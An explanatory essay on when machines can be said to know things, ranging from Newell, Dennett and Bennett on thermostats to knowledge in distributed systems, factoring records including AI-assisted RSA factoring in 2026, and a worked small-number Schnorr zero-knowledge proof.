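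Newell used "knowledge" more broadly than usual. Knowledge in his sense can be false, because he followed other AI researchers in using the word for what philosophers would call belief. As in Moore's logic, it also includes everything that follows from what the agent has stored. Newell accepted this as an approximation, which is useful for predicting whether people can find their own bedroom but not whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up.

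Sometimes it is impossible to predict what an agent will do even with complete information about its knowledge and goals. In Frank Stockton's story "The Lady, or the Tiger?", a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger and which hides a beautiful rival, whom her lover must marry if he opens that door. She signals to him which door to choose. She wants him to live but does not want the rival to have him, so the principle of rationality does not determine which door she pointed to. Newell concluded that the knowledge level is "radically incomplete", and that whole ranges of behaviour can only be explained at the level of the program.

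### One behaviour, two explanations

Because Newell's observer ascribes goals and knowledge together, the same behaviour can fit more than one combination. Suppose a school caretaker turns on the heating whenever the dial in the hall reads below 20 degrees. Perhaps she wants the hall to be at least 20 degrees and thinks the dial is accurate. Or perhaps she wants it to be at least 18 and thinks the dial reads two degrees too high. If g is the temperature she wants and b is the number of degrees by which she thinks the dial reads too high, she turns the heating on when

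reading − b < g, or in other words when reading < g + b.

Her behaviour shows that g + b is 20, but it doesn't reveal either number. (She might even want 25 degrees and think that the dial reads five degrees too low.)

To separate the explanations, an observer has to change the person's belief about the dial without changing her goal. Suppose an engineer checks the dial while she watches and finds it accurate. If she wanted 20 degrees, she will act as before. If she wanted 18, she will now leave the heating off when the dial reads 19.

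Suppose she turns it on at 19. A defender of the second explanation could say that she doesn't trust the engineer. But this adds another belief, and further trials would probably require more, so McCarthy's preference for fewer beliefs would count against that explanation. He compared ascribing beliefs to breaking a cipher, where a very short message may have two different solutions but a longer one almost never does.

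A thermostat that switches on below 20 degrees also fits both explanations. But it has no way to take in an engineer's assurance that its sensor is accurate. Nothing it could do would favour one explanation over the other, so it seems more sensible to say that there is no fact about which is right than to say that the thermostat has a hidden opinion of its sensor.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance is to predict from the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will do what its designer intended. People predict alarm clocks this way, usually without caring whether there is a spring or a battery inside. The intentional stance is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and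 want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly.

Dennett's rule is to assume that a system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, for example that somebody lied. Dennett considers any system a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour.

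Newell thought he and Dennett were trying to describe the same class of systems, but he took the knowledge level to be real, while Dennett's stances seemed to him to exist only in the eye of the observer. *True Believers* reduces this difference, because Dennett wrote there that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that if they do, its success or failure is an objective fact.

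Minsky gave the observer a larger role. In *Knowing*, he concluded that Jack's remark that Mary knows geometry "tells us more about Jack than about Mary". Minsky thought people rarely notice how much depends on the speaker because they assume a typical speaker with typical questions. He applied the point even to what people say about themselves, since the part of a person's mind that claims to know geometry has little in common with the parts that do it. But his conclusion is too strong if Jack says what he would ask, because whether Mary can answer those questions depends on her.

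### Is the test too easy?

Many people think an argument is flawed if it implies that a thermostat has beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle calls McCarthy's claim his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for computers. Searle recalls that when he asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, McCarthy answered with the three beliefs.

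Worse examples are easy to find. A simple sorting program goes through a list such as 7, 3, 9, compares neighbouring numbers, and swaps any two that are in the wrong order. An observer could say that it wants the list to be in order, knows that 7 is larger than 3, and knows that swapping them will help. The observer could also say that a falling stone wants to be as low as possible and knows which way is down. Dennett considered the lectern he was speaking from. Someone could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, which would correctly predict that it does not move.

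*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that if an agent succeeds in regulating its environment, as a thermostat regulates a room, then an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that environment and updating them roughly according to the rules of probability. If the agent would also succeed in some imaginary environment, the observer can interpret it as having beliefs about that one instead. So the existence of such an interpretation shows only that the agent succeeds. The paper notes that a simpler interpretation may make more sense.

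Dennett's answer to the lectern example was that ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern doesn't help us predict anything new. Everyone already knew that it would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The stone fails for a similar reason. Physics predicts that it will fall about 20 metres in the first two seconds, and supposing that it wants to get lower adds nothing to this. That supposition also leads to wrong predictions, since a stone on a ledge will stay there even if it could get much lower by moving a centimetre to the left. Anyone who knows that the sorting program sorts lists can already predict its output.

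But predictive gain depends on what the observer knows. A tenant may find it helpful to think of the thermostat as wanting the room to be warm, while the engineer who designed it does not. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict all human behaviour from the movements of particles, without ascribing beliefs to anyone. He argued that this would not show that people have no beliefs, because the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones to order 500 shares, but they might not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

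McCarthy had a different example, which suggests that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't always replace the intentional stance. He imagined robots built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple fixed rule. The robots know the rule and the starting state of their whole world. They still can't calculate its future in time to use the result, because a robot with a general method for doing so could predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claimed, without a proof, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and goals to the other robots.

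This answers the worry about Martians better than the worry about thermostats, because predictive gain can also turn up where nobody wants to ascribe beliefs. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. He used this idea to protect Dennett's water pump, and the prediction was useful even though lightning doesn't know anything.

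A thermostat uses its information for one thing. Dennett pointed out that the same control mechanism, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside it marks its state as being about heat. He then imagined giving it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to infer that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gave it the ability to buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and makes it more natural to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of this room. Dennett saw "no magic moment" at which a mere mechanism becomes a believer.

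The sorting program does badly here too. It uses the fact that 7 is larger than 3 only to decide whether to swap them, and it can't report whether 5 is on the list.

The range of uses a program can make of its information is a good guide to how much belief to ascribe to it. McCarthy thought that the chess programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and he blamed many of their weaknesses on this. A narrow range may not rule out knowledge altogether. A woman may use a safe's combination only to open the safe, though she could also write it down or notice that it contains her birthday. The person asking partly decides how many such extra uses a knower needs, as Minsky would expect.

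Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepted most of Dennett's approach but wanted a rule that would exclude thermostats. He described an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single stimulus produces a single pattern of movement, so there is no need to say that the animal wants food or thinks it is about to get some. A fox, by contrast, might chase one rabbit across a field, dig for another in a burrow, and wait in the grass for a third. The sights and smells differ each time, and so do the movements. But in each case the fox can do something likely to get it food, and does it. Saying that the fox wants food and does what it thinks will provide it captures this pattern, which a list of triggers would miss. Bennett held that talk of beliefs and desires is justified only when it unifies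 behaviour in this way, and he called this the unity condition.

The thermostat fails the test because the same kind of reading always produces the same kind of signal. The sorting program looks more promising because it can put any list in order, but it always does so by the same comparison and swap. Suppose the list is 7, 3, 9 and the memory cell holding the 7 is stuck. A typical program would try to swap the 7 with the 3, copy the 7 into the second place, and fail to write the 3 into the first. It would finish with 7, 7, 9, which is in order but has lost the 3. An agent that wanted to sort the original numbers and knew the cell was stuck would have put the 3 somewhere else.

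This reply goes the furthest of the three because it identifies something missing from the thermostat's behaviour and doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about wiring. It also explains why complexity alone isn't enough. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* points out in a note that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet harder to ascribe beliefs to. The condition still leaves borderline cases because unity comes in degrees, as Bennett agreed. It also concerns only behaviour, so it cannot settle whether the right behaviour is enough for understanding.

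McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, still held that mind has to be understood "a feature at a time", and that a system can have a few beliefs without having the rest of a mind. He and Bennett could agree about everything a thermostat does and still disagree about whether to call any of it belief. They would disagree less if the thermostat could also close a window, draw the curtains or send someone for a heater, depending on which would warm the room that day.

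## A processor that holds a number but cannot find its factors

Engineers who design networks of computers talk about what a machine knows because it helps them get their programs right. They say, for example, that once a machine has received an acknowledgement, it knows that the other machine is ready. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) notes that the machine may be running a ten-line program, and that saying it knows something doesn't imply that it has feelings or self-awareness. Such remarks rest on an exact definition of knowledge, which works well for messages and acknowledgements. But the definition also implies that a computer storing a number hundreds of digits long knows the number's factors, even if nobody can find them.

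### What a local state rules out

A distributed system consists of several processes, meaning running programs, that exchange messages. The local state of a process is everything in its memory. The global state consists of all the local states together with whatever else matters, such as messages still in transit. Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, gives the standard definition. In slightly simplified notation:

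K_i φ holds in global state s if and only if φ holds in every possible global state t such that t_i = s_i.

Here s_i is the local state of process i when the global state is s. So a process knows a statement if the statement is true in every global state compatible with the contents of its memory. Moore used possible worlds in the same way for the man at the safe, but he stipulated which worlds the man could not rule out. For a process, its memory and the design of the system determine which global states it cannot rule out.

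Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, apply the definition to a sender and a receiver on an unreliable line. The sender has one bit, a 0 or a 1, to pass on. The line sometimes loses messages, though we can assume that it never alters them. The sender transmits the bit in every round until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements once it has the bit, and never stops. If the bit is 1, the system can be in three situations:

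| What has got through | Sender's memory | Receiver's memory | Does the receiver know the bit? | Does the sender know that the receiver has it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, no acknowledgement | empty | no | no |
| The bit | 1, no acknowledgement | 1 | yes | no |
| The bit and an acknowledgement | 1, acknowledgement | 1 | yes | yes |

When nothing has got through, the receiver's memory is just as it would be if the bit were 0, so the receiver doesn't know the bit. Once the bit arrives, the receiver knows it. The sender's memory has not changed, however, so the sender doesn't know that the bit has arrived until an acknowledgement comes back. (The receiver never finds out whether an acknowledgement got through.)

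The sender's program is "if an acknowledgement has arrived, do nothing; otherwise send the bit". It computes nothing about knowledge. But a designer can start with a more general instruction, "if you know that the receiver has the bit, do nothing; otherwise send the bit", and work out what it requires on a particular network. On the unreliable line, the sender has to wait for an acknowledgement. If every message is sure to arrive in the round it is sent, one transmission is enough. If every message takes exactly five rounds, a sender that waits for an acknowledgement transmits the bit ten times, while one that follows the general instruction transmits it five times, because by then it knows that the first copy has arrived. The designer does this reasoning in advance, so the finished program may only have to count to five.

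Even five transmissions are wasteful if the first is sure to arrive. The obvious improvement is to stop once the sender knows the receiver will eventually get the bit, but no program can follow that instruction. The definition implies that the sender knows how its own program behaves. If the program will send the bit, the sender knows the bit will arrive, so it should not send it. If the program will never send the bit, the sender knows the bit won't arrive, so it should send it. Halpern, Moses and two co-authors put this instruction in a draft of their textbook and took several months to notice the problem. Halpern and Moses repair the instruction by having the sender stop when it believes the bit would arrive even if it sent nothing more.

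A process's knowledge can also change while its memory stays the same. In one of Halpern's examples, a process can read a counter, y, but not another variable, x. If x could have started with any value, the process never knows that x is 0. If the designers ensure that x always starts at 0 and nothing changes it, the process always knows that x is 0, even though it has received no message about x. This sense of "knows" suits designers, who need to decide whether the process can safely act as if x were 0. It is less helpful for working out what the process itself can do with the fact.

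### The factors of 8051

Suppose a process stores the number N = 8051, and its program can only display the number on request. Since 8051 = 83 × 97 in every possible global state, the stored number is the product of 83 and 97 in every state compatible with the process's memory. By the definition, the process knows the factors, although its program can't divide.

A person could find the factors of 8051 in a few minutes. Dividing it by each prime in turn succeeds at the 23rd attempt. It is quicker to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). But the argument that the process knows the factors doesn't depend on how hard they are to find. Suppose N has 270 digits and is the product of two primes with 135 digits each. More than 10^131 primes are smaller than either factor, so trying them in turn is hopeless. By that argument, a process that stores N still knows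 both factors.

RSA, a widely used method of encryption, relies on the difficulty of this task. The owner of an RSA key publishes N and keeps its two prime factors secret. Scientific American explains that someone who knows both primes can decrypt the messages. But the published key and an encrypted message together determine the original text. By the definition, an eavesdropper who has stored both already knows that text, so RSA does not keep messages secret.

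In the sense introduced earlier, N carries all the information about its factors, and under the definition, a process knows any information it carries.

This definition is still useful as an upper limit on what a process can use. If the receiver's memory is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1, no program can make the receiver reliably print the right one. So a process that does not know something by this definition cannot use it. The converse is also true in the sender and receiver example, because working out the bit from the receiver's memory takes almost no computation. It fails for N and its factors because the processor cannot do the computation needed to get the factors from N.

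### Logical omniscience

The same result holds for every kind of inference, as a short proof shows.

1. Suppose process i knows φ, and also knows that φ implies ψ.
2. Take any global state t that is compatible with i's local state. By the definition, φ is true in t, and so is "φ implies ψ".
3. Therefore ψ is true in t.
4. Since t could have been any compatible state, ψ is true in all of them. So i knows ψ.

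Any statement that is true in all possible states is true in all the states compatible with a process's memory, so every process knows it. Even a process with an empty memory knows that 8051 = 83 × 97, along with every other truth of arithmetic. A process that stores 8051 knows only one more thing, which is that this number is in its memory.

A knower of this kind knows everything that follows from what it knows, a property logicians call logical omniscience. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) says that this may be a fair assumption about an agent that reasons very well, though not about a typical human. The assumption causes no problem in Moore's example, where the man at the safe only has to infer that he should dial a number he already knows. But when the task is to factor large numbers, the assumption is false for every person and every computer, however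 powerful their reasoning.

### What the process's own algorithm can answer

In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed a repair called algorithmic knowledge. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* explains it by distinguishing implicit from explicit knowledge. A process implicitly knows whatever it knows under the original definition, but explicitly knows only what it can compute. Each process has an algorithm that takes a statement and answers "Yes", "No" or "?", and the process explicitly knows the statement if the answer is "Yes". A process that can only display N answers "?" to any statement about the factors, so it does not explicitly know them. Explicit knowledge also avoids logical omniscience, because an algorithm may answer "Yes" to φ and to "φ implies ψ" but "?" to ψ.

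An algorithm that always answers "Yes" would give a process explicit knowledge of everything, including falsehoods. The usual response is to consider only sound algorithms, whose definite answers are correct.

Factoring raises a worse problem. Suppose a process can multiply, and a tester asks whether N is the product of 83 and 97. The process multiplies them, compares the result with N and correctly answers "Yes". It could do the same with two 135-digit primes in a fraction of a second. So it explicitly knows that N is their product, although it could never have found them. Moore's criterion for knowing a combination is that there is some particular number which the person knows to be the combination. That doesn't rule out this case, because there are two particular numbers that the process knows to be the factors, in the sense that it would say "Yes" if someone suggested them. The tester's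 question contains the answer, so to exclude such cases the tester has to ask "What are the factors of N?" instead.

The tester also has to know which algorithm the process uses. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* considers an eavesdropper called Eve. In a common idealisation, the Dolev-Yao adversary, she can take messages apart but can decrypt only those whose keys she has. Designers can then calculate exactly which messages this idealised Eve could read, but a real eavesdropper with a better algorithm could read more.

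### Setting a limit on the work

Algorithmic knowledge by itself has no time limit. Given enough time, an algorithm that tries every possible divisor will factor a 270-digit number. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* therefore suggests a notion of "feasible" knowledge, limited to what a process can derive with an efficient algorithm, such as one that runs in polynomial time. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For example, doubling the number of digits might multiply the work by eight. Trial division does not qualify, because adding two digits to the number multiplies the possible divisors to try by about ten.

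Polynomial time describes how an algorithm's running time grows as its inputs get longer, so it implies nothing about any one number. For every N, there is a very fast program with the factors already typed into it, and a polynomial-time algorithm could still take a billion years on the number someone needs to factor. To judge a particular process, a tester has to set a specific limit, such as an hour on a certain machine.

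Any such limit sets an arbitrary boundary between knowing and not knowing. A process counts as knowing the factors of 8051 if it may try 23 primes, but not if it may try only 22. This matters little if the tester reports the amount of work needed instead of a yes or no. "It can find the factors after 23 divisions" is more informative than "it knows the factors" and less open to dispute.

### Information available for action

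Logical omniscience was a particular problem for the philosopher Robert Stalnaker because he held that the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Since 8051 = 83 × 97 and 1 + 1 = 2 are both true in every possible world, they have the same content, and it is hard to see how anyone could know one and not the other. In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), he explored the idea that knowledge is information available to guide an agent's actions. On this view, an agent that has stored a sentence does not yet know it if it can't retrieve the sentence when it matters. The agent can also know facts it never stored, as long as it can use them whenever they are needed.

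Whether information is available depends on the task. The philosopher Lawrence Powers gave the example of naming a four-letter English word that ends in E-N-Y. Many people can't think of one, although they would say at once that "deny" ends in those letters. Similarly, a process that stores a public RSA key can use it to encrypt a message or check a suggested factor, but not to decrypt a message. We can say which tasks the information is available for without deciding whether the process simply knows the factors.

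This is very close to the functional test, and it doesn't specify how much work an agent may do before the information stops counting as available. Almost all information takes some work to use. Someone who needs five seconds to multiply 12 by 13 arguably already knew the answer, unlike someone who needs five years to factor a number.

It also leaves open what a person learns on discovering that 8051 is 83 × 97, if the equation has no content that is new to them. Stalnaker answered that they learn a fact about language, namely that the expressions "8051" and "83 × 97" stand for the same number. But anyone who understands decimal notation and multiplication knows the rules that determine what both expressions stand for. If people know everything that follows from what they know, they already know that the expressions stand for the same number, so the original problem remains.

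### Known and unknown primes

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson offers a way to measure the missing work using computational complexity, the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43112609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. There are infinitely many primes, so there must be a smallest prime greater than that number, which we can call p′. This description fits exactly one number, yet nobody would accept p′ as the new largest known prime.

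It is hard to say why we know 2^43112609 − 1 but not p′, the next prime after it. People can know the first number without having written out its digits, and a program that tested one number after another would eventually reach p′. Aaronson suggests the difference is that we have an efficient algorithm for turning the expression 2^k − 1 into digits, whereas in 2011 nobody knew a comparably efficient algorithm that was guaranteed to find the next prime.

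Moore's logic can't make this distinction. "The combination of this safe" picks out different numbers in different possible worlds, but the next prime after 2^43112609 − 1 is the same number in every world, so the logic implies that everybody knows it. Aaronson's account separates the two primes, and it handles factoring too. Someone who has both factors can find N with one multiplication. Someone who has only N has a description of the factors, "the two primes whose product is N", and no known efficient way to turn it into digits on an ordinary computer. (Cryptographers build a similar requirement into the knowledge extractor, a procedure for getting a secret out of a program, which must be efficient.)

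On this account, what people know can depend on whether a theorem has been proved. Primes around the size of 2^43112609 − 1 are about 30 million apart on average, but some gaps could be much larger. If mathematicians proved that the gaps are always short enough, testing the numbers one by one would be a provably efficient way to find the next prime, p′, and both p′ and the prime after it would become known primes. That seems right, since anyone with enough computing time could then find them.

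### The records of September 2026

The RSA Factoring Challenge was a contest to factor a list of numbers, each the product of two large primes. In February 2020, a team factored one of them, RSA-250, which has 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), the job would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years, and the team spread it over tens of thousands of machines. RSA-250 held the record until September 3, 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, which has 862 bits. *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (Gudipati, 2026), an entry on a public website about primes, gives the larger factor.

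Sixteen days later Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with the help of the AI model Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) prints the number and both its factors, so anyone can check the result with one multiplication. The last three digits are easy to check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

Lu used the number field sieve, as the 2020 team had. This algorithm elaborates on the trick of writing 8051 as 90² − 7². It collects arithmetical relations, 13.85 billion of them for RSA-260, and combines them to find two squares whose difference is a multiple of N. *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak-language report by kjfriedo, describes how Lu and AI coding agents moved the heaviest steps to graphics processors (GPUs), which made the search for relations about ten times cheaper. The computation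 took about 4,900 GPU-days and cost an estimated $414,000. For RSA-896, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) gives a figure of about 30 GPU-years in ten days, or roughly 1,100 GPUs running at once.

By the possible-states definition, a laptop that had stored RSA-896 for years knew the factors all along. If the test is to find them within an hour using the laptop's own software, the laptop failed before September 19 and would still fail. It could look them up on Weis's page, but a test that allows this lets it copy the answer. With 1,100 GPUs, ten days and the right software, the same stored number is enough to find the factors.

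The change is greater over longer periods. In March 1999, the Netscape web browser came with a 512-bit key belonging to a Canadian company that certified websites. Later that year, a team factored a challenge number of that size for the first time. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) found the key in an archived copy of the browser and factored it for fun on a desktop computer.

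Websites now use keys of at least 2048 bits. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one with the number field sieve would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. If RSA-896 takes 30 GPU-years, a 2048-bit key would take about a trillion.

A better algorithm could change this without faster machines. In November 2026 there were rumours that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method of factoring, though The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation. If somebody published a fast enough method, a computer storing a 2048-bit key would still be unable to factor it with its old program, but its owner could install a new one. The new program would contain no information about that key, but the computer could use it to find the key's factors.

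## A prover that shows it holds a secret without revealing it

A person can prove that they know a secret without revealing it. In WIRED's *Zero-knowledge proofs explained in 5 levels of difficulty* (2021), the computer scientist Amit Sahai demonstrates this to a teenager. He tells her that he knows the combination of a locked box. The teenager writes a private note and slips it into the box. Sahai opens the box and reads the note aloud: "My dog is named Doug." The teenager now has good evidence that Sahai knows the combination, but still doesn't know what it is.

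As with any safe, Sahai could have guessed luckily or forced the lock. (Viewers of the video have a further reason for doubt, since the two of them could have agreed beforehand what the note would say.)

In cryptography, one party can prove to another that it holds a secret number without revealing the number. Cryptographers call the first party the prover and the second the verifier. If the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true, the exchange is a zero-knowledge proof. Such proofs can be used for logging in. Feige, Fiat and Shamir (1987), in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, point out that when people show a card or type a password, a dishonest verifier can copy it and pose as them later. A zero-knowledge proof gives the verifier nothing to copy.

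### Secrets that certainly exist

Suppose Alice publishes a number h and keeps secret an exponent x for which g^x = h, where g is a publicly known number. Proving that such an exponent exists would not identify her, as Lindell explains in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge*. In the number systems that cryptographers use for this purpose, every possible h has such an exponent, so a stranger could truthfully make the same statement. Similarly, a shortest route exists between any two towns, but a particular taxi driver may not know it.

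The verifier needs to find out something about Alice rather than about h, so cryptographers had to define what it means for a person or machine to know a string such as x, which they call the witness. Shafi Goldwasser, who introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985 with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, seems to have been wary of the task. The online textbook chapter *Proofs and algorithms* quotes her as saying "Let's not try to define knowledge, but try to define zero-knowledge."

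Course notes from MIT argue that it is too strict to say a machine knows the witness only if the witness is somewhere in its memory, because the machine might store it in another form, such as base64, a common way of rewriting data as ordinary characters. In the chapter *Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* of his textbook *Foundations of Cryptography* (2001), Oded Goldreich instead links knowing to the ability to do something, at the very least to write down what one knows. He does this because dictionaries tend to explain knowing in terms of awareness, which is little help with machines.

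But a program that identifies Alice without revealing x will never print x, so it is unclear in what sense it *can* write x down. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, answer that it can if somebody could modify it to do so. More exactly, there must be an efficient procedure, which they call a knowledge extractor, that queries the program and computes the witness from its answers.

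Lindell shows why the details of the definition matter by trying simpler ones. If Alice's program counted as knowing x whenever some program prints x, every program would know x, because there is always a program with x written into it. The extractor therefore has to be a general procedure that works with any prover and gets the witness by using that prover. It must also succeed whenever the prover convinces the verifier, because otherwise convincing the verifier would not be evidence of knowledge.

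Feige and colleagues report that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff had suggested something similar in a parenthetical remark, informally defining a prover as knowing S if some efficient machine with complete control over the prover prints S. Feige and colleagues found this too broad to use unchanged, because a prover might hold S in some bizarre way that a particular verifier could never detect. Their own definition therefore applies only to provers that convince the verifier.

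### The Schnorr protocol with small numbers

A protocol named after the German cryptographer Claus Schnorr is short enough to work through by hand. Take p = 23, and after every multiplication keep only the remainder on dividing by 23. The powers of g = 2 are then

2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1

after which they repeat, because 2^11 = 2048, which is one more than 89 × 23. So in an exponent only the remainder on dividing by q = 11 matters.

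Alice's secret is 7, and she has published 2^7 mod 23, which is 13. Anyone can find the 7 by going through the powers of 2 mod 23 in order until they reach 13. In real systems the list of powers is far too long for that, and although the public value determines the secret, no known method on an ordinary computer would find it in a reasonable time.

To prove that she knows the secret, Alice does the following.

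1. She picks a random exponent, say 5, and sends the verifier 2^5, which is 9. This is her commitment.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3.
3. Alice multiplies the challenge by her secret, adds the random exponent, and sends the remainder on dividing by 11. Here 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, so she sends 4.
4. The verifier checks that 2 to the power of the response equals the commitment times 13 to the power of the challenge.

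The check works because 2^(5 + 3 × 7) = 2^5 × (2^7)^3, and the verifier already has both 2^5 and 2^7. If the challenge had been 8, Alice would have sent 6.

| | Challenge 3 | Challenge 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's response | 5 + 3 × 7 = 26, which leaves 4 | 5 + 8 × 7 = 61, which leaves 6 |
| 2 to the power of the response | 2^4 = 16 | 2^6 = 64, which leaves 18 |
| 9 times 13 to the power of the challenge | 9 × 12 = 108, which leaves 16 | 9 × 2 = 18 |

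Now suppose Alice is a computer program, and someone wants to extract its secret without reading its memory. The extractor runs the program until it has sent the commitment 9, and saves a copy of its state. It sends the challenge 3 and receives 4. Then it restores the saved state, as if the first challenge had never happened, sends 8 and receives 6. If r is the random exponent and x the secret, the extractor has two equations, in which only remainders on dividing by 11 matter:

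r + 3x = 4

r + 8x = 6

Subtracting the first from the second gives 5x = 2. To divide by 5, the extractor multiplies by 9, because 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves 1. So

x = (6 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves 7.

The extractor used only the program's answers, so the calculation would work on any program that gave acceptable answers to both challenges.

### Lucky provers

Bob does not know Alice's secret, but he can still pass the check if he guesses the challenge in advance. Suppose he guesses 3. He chooses his response first, say 1, and works out that the commitment must be 4, because 4 × 13^3 leaves a remainder of 2, which is 2^1. He sends 4, and if the challenge is 3, he replies with 1 and passes. He can't answer any other challenge, because answers to two challenges with the same commitment would let him work out the secret as the extractor did. His chance of success is therefore 1 in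 11.

Bellare and Goldreich allow for this with a number they call the knowledge error, κ. It is roughly the probability that the verifier accepts a prover who doesn't know the witness, and here it is 1/11. Let p be the probability that a given prover convinces the verifier. Their definition requires a single extractor which, for every prover with p greater than κ, outputs the witness in an average number of steps no greater than

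n^k / (p − κ)

where n is the length of the public input and k is a constant. They also require that some prover can always convince the verifier, since otherwise a verifier that rejected everyone would satisfy the definition.

Suppose a faulty program answers only challenges 3 and 8. It passes with probability 2/11, which exceeds the knowledge error, and the extractor can find its secret by trying all eleven challenges on the same commitment. A program that answers only challenge 3 passes with probability 1/11. The definition guarantees nothing about this program, which could be either Alice's with a worse fault or Bob's.

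Repeating the protocol reduces the error. Bob's chance of passing three times in a row is 1/11 × 1/11 × 1/11, or 1 in 1,331, and Bellare and Goldreich prove that sequential repetition shrinks the knowledge error in essentially this way against any prover. (Real versions of the Schnorr protocol have so many possible challenges that a single run is enough.)

Feige and colleagues' definition, like another from the same year by Martin Tompa and Heather Woll, required an extractor only for provers that succeed reasonably often, on the reasoning that very rare successes can safely be ignored. Bellare and Goldreich objected that this leaves a gap. Cryptographers call a probability negligible if, as the input length n grows, it eventually stays below 1/n, below 1/n², below 1/n³, and so on for every power. The earlier definitions applied to provers whose success probability eventually stays above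 one of these bounds. But a prover might succeed with probability 1/n on some inputs, 1/n² on others, 1/n³ on others, and so on, with each rate recurring for longer and longer inputs. The earlier definitions didn't require an extractor for this prover, because its success probability doesn't stay above any of the bounds. Yet that probability is not negligible, because it keeps returning to 1/n.

This matters when a proof of knowledge is one step in a longer exchange. Suppose Alice will send Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he first convinces her that he already has it. Intuitively, Bob learns nothing from her. To prove this, a cryptographer shows that Bob could have produced the whole conversation without Alice. If he fails to convince her, she sends no solution, so none has to be reproduced. If he succeeds, the cryptographer runs the extractor on Bob to get the solution Alice would have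 sent. The extractor must therefore work even if Bob succeeds only occasionally.

It also explains why the extractor may take longer with less successful provers. If the knowledge error is zero and Bob convinces Alice once in a thousand attempts, extraction may take around a thousand units of work, but the cryptographer needs it only once in a thousand conversations, so the average is one unit per conversation. Bellare and Goldreich add that the earlier definition was good enough for Feige and colleagues' purposes but caused problems when other researchers used it inside larger protocols.

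An extractor that is fast on average can still take extremely long on some runs. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich proposed a stricter definition in which the extractor must always finish within a fixed polynomial number of steps and may fail only with negligible probability. Some well-known protocols meet this standard, but he conjectured that others satisfy only the original definition. Later work by Boaz Barak and others supports the conjecture, under assumptions about which problems are hard. So whether a machine counts as having proved that it knows something can depend on whether the time limit applies to every run or only to the average.

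### Why the verifier can't do what the extractor does

It may seem that a protocol can't both allow extraction and be zero-knowledge. If the extractor can work out Alice's secret from her responses, the verifier should be able to do the same.

The extractor can compute Alice's secret because it gets two responses to the same commitment. It rewinds her to the moment after she sent the commitment and gives her a different challenge. A verifier at the other end of a telephone line can't rewind her, so it gets only one response to each commitment. Alice picks a new random exponent each time she logs in, so the verifier can't combine a response from Monday with one from Tuesday.

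Bob's method of cheating also shows why a single conversation reveals nothing. By choosing the challenge and the response first, he can write down a complete conversation (commitment 4, challenge 3, response 1) that passes the check. There are 11 × 11 = 121 conversations that pass. All 121 are equally likely when Alice and the verifier follow the protocol, and also when Bob picks the challenge and response at random. So the verifier could produce the same kind of record without Alice or the secret. Sahai describes this as the central insight of zero knowledge, that hearing what you can already predict gives you no new knowledge.

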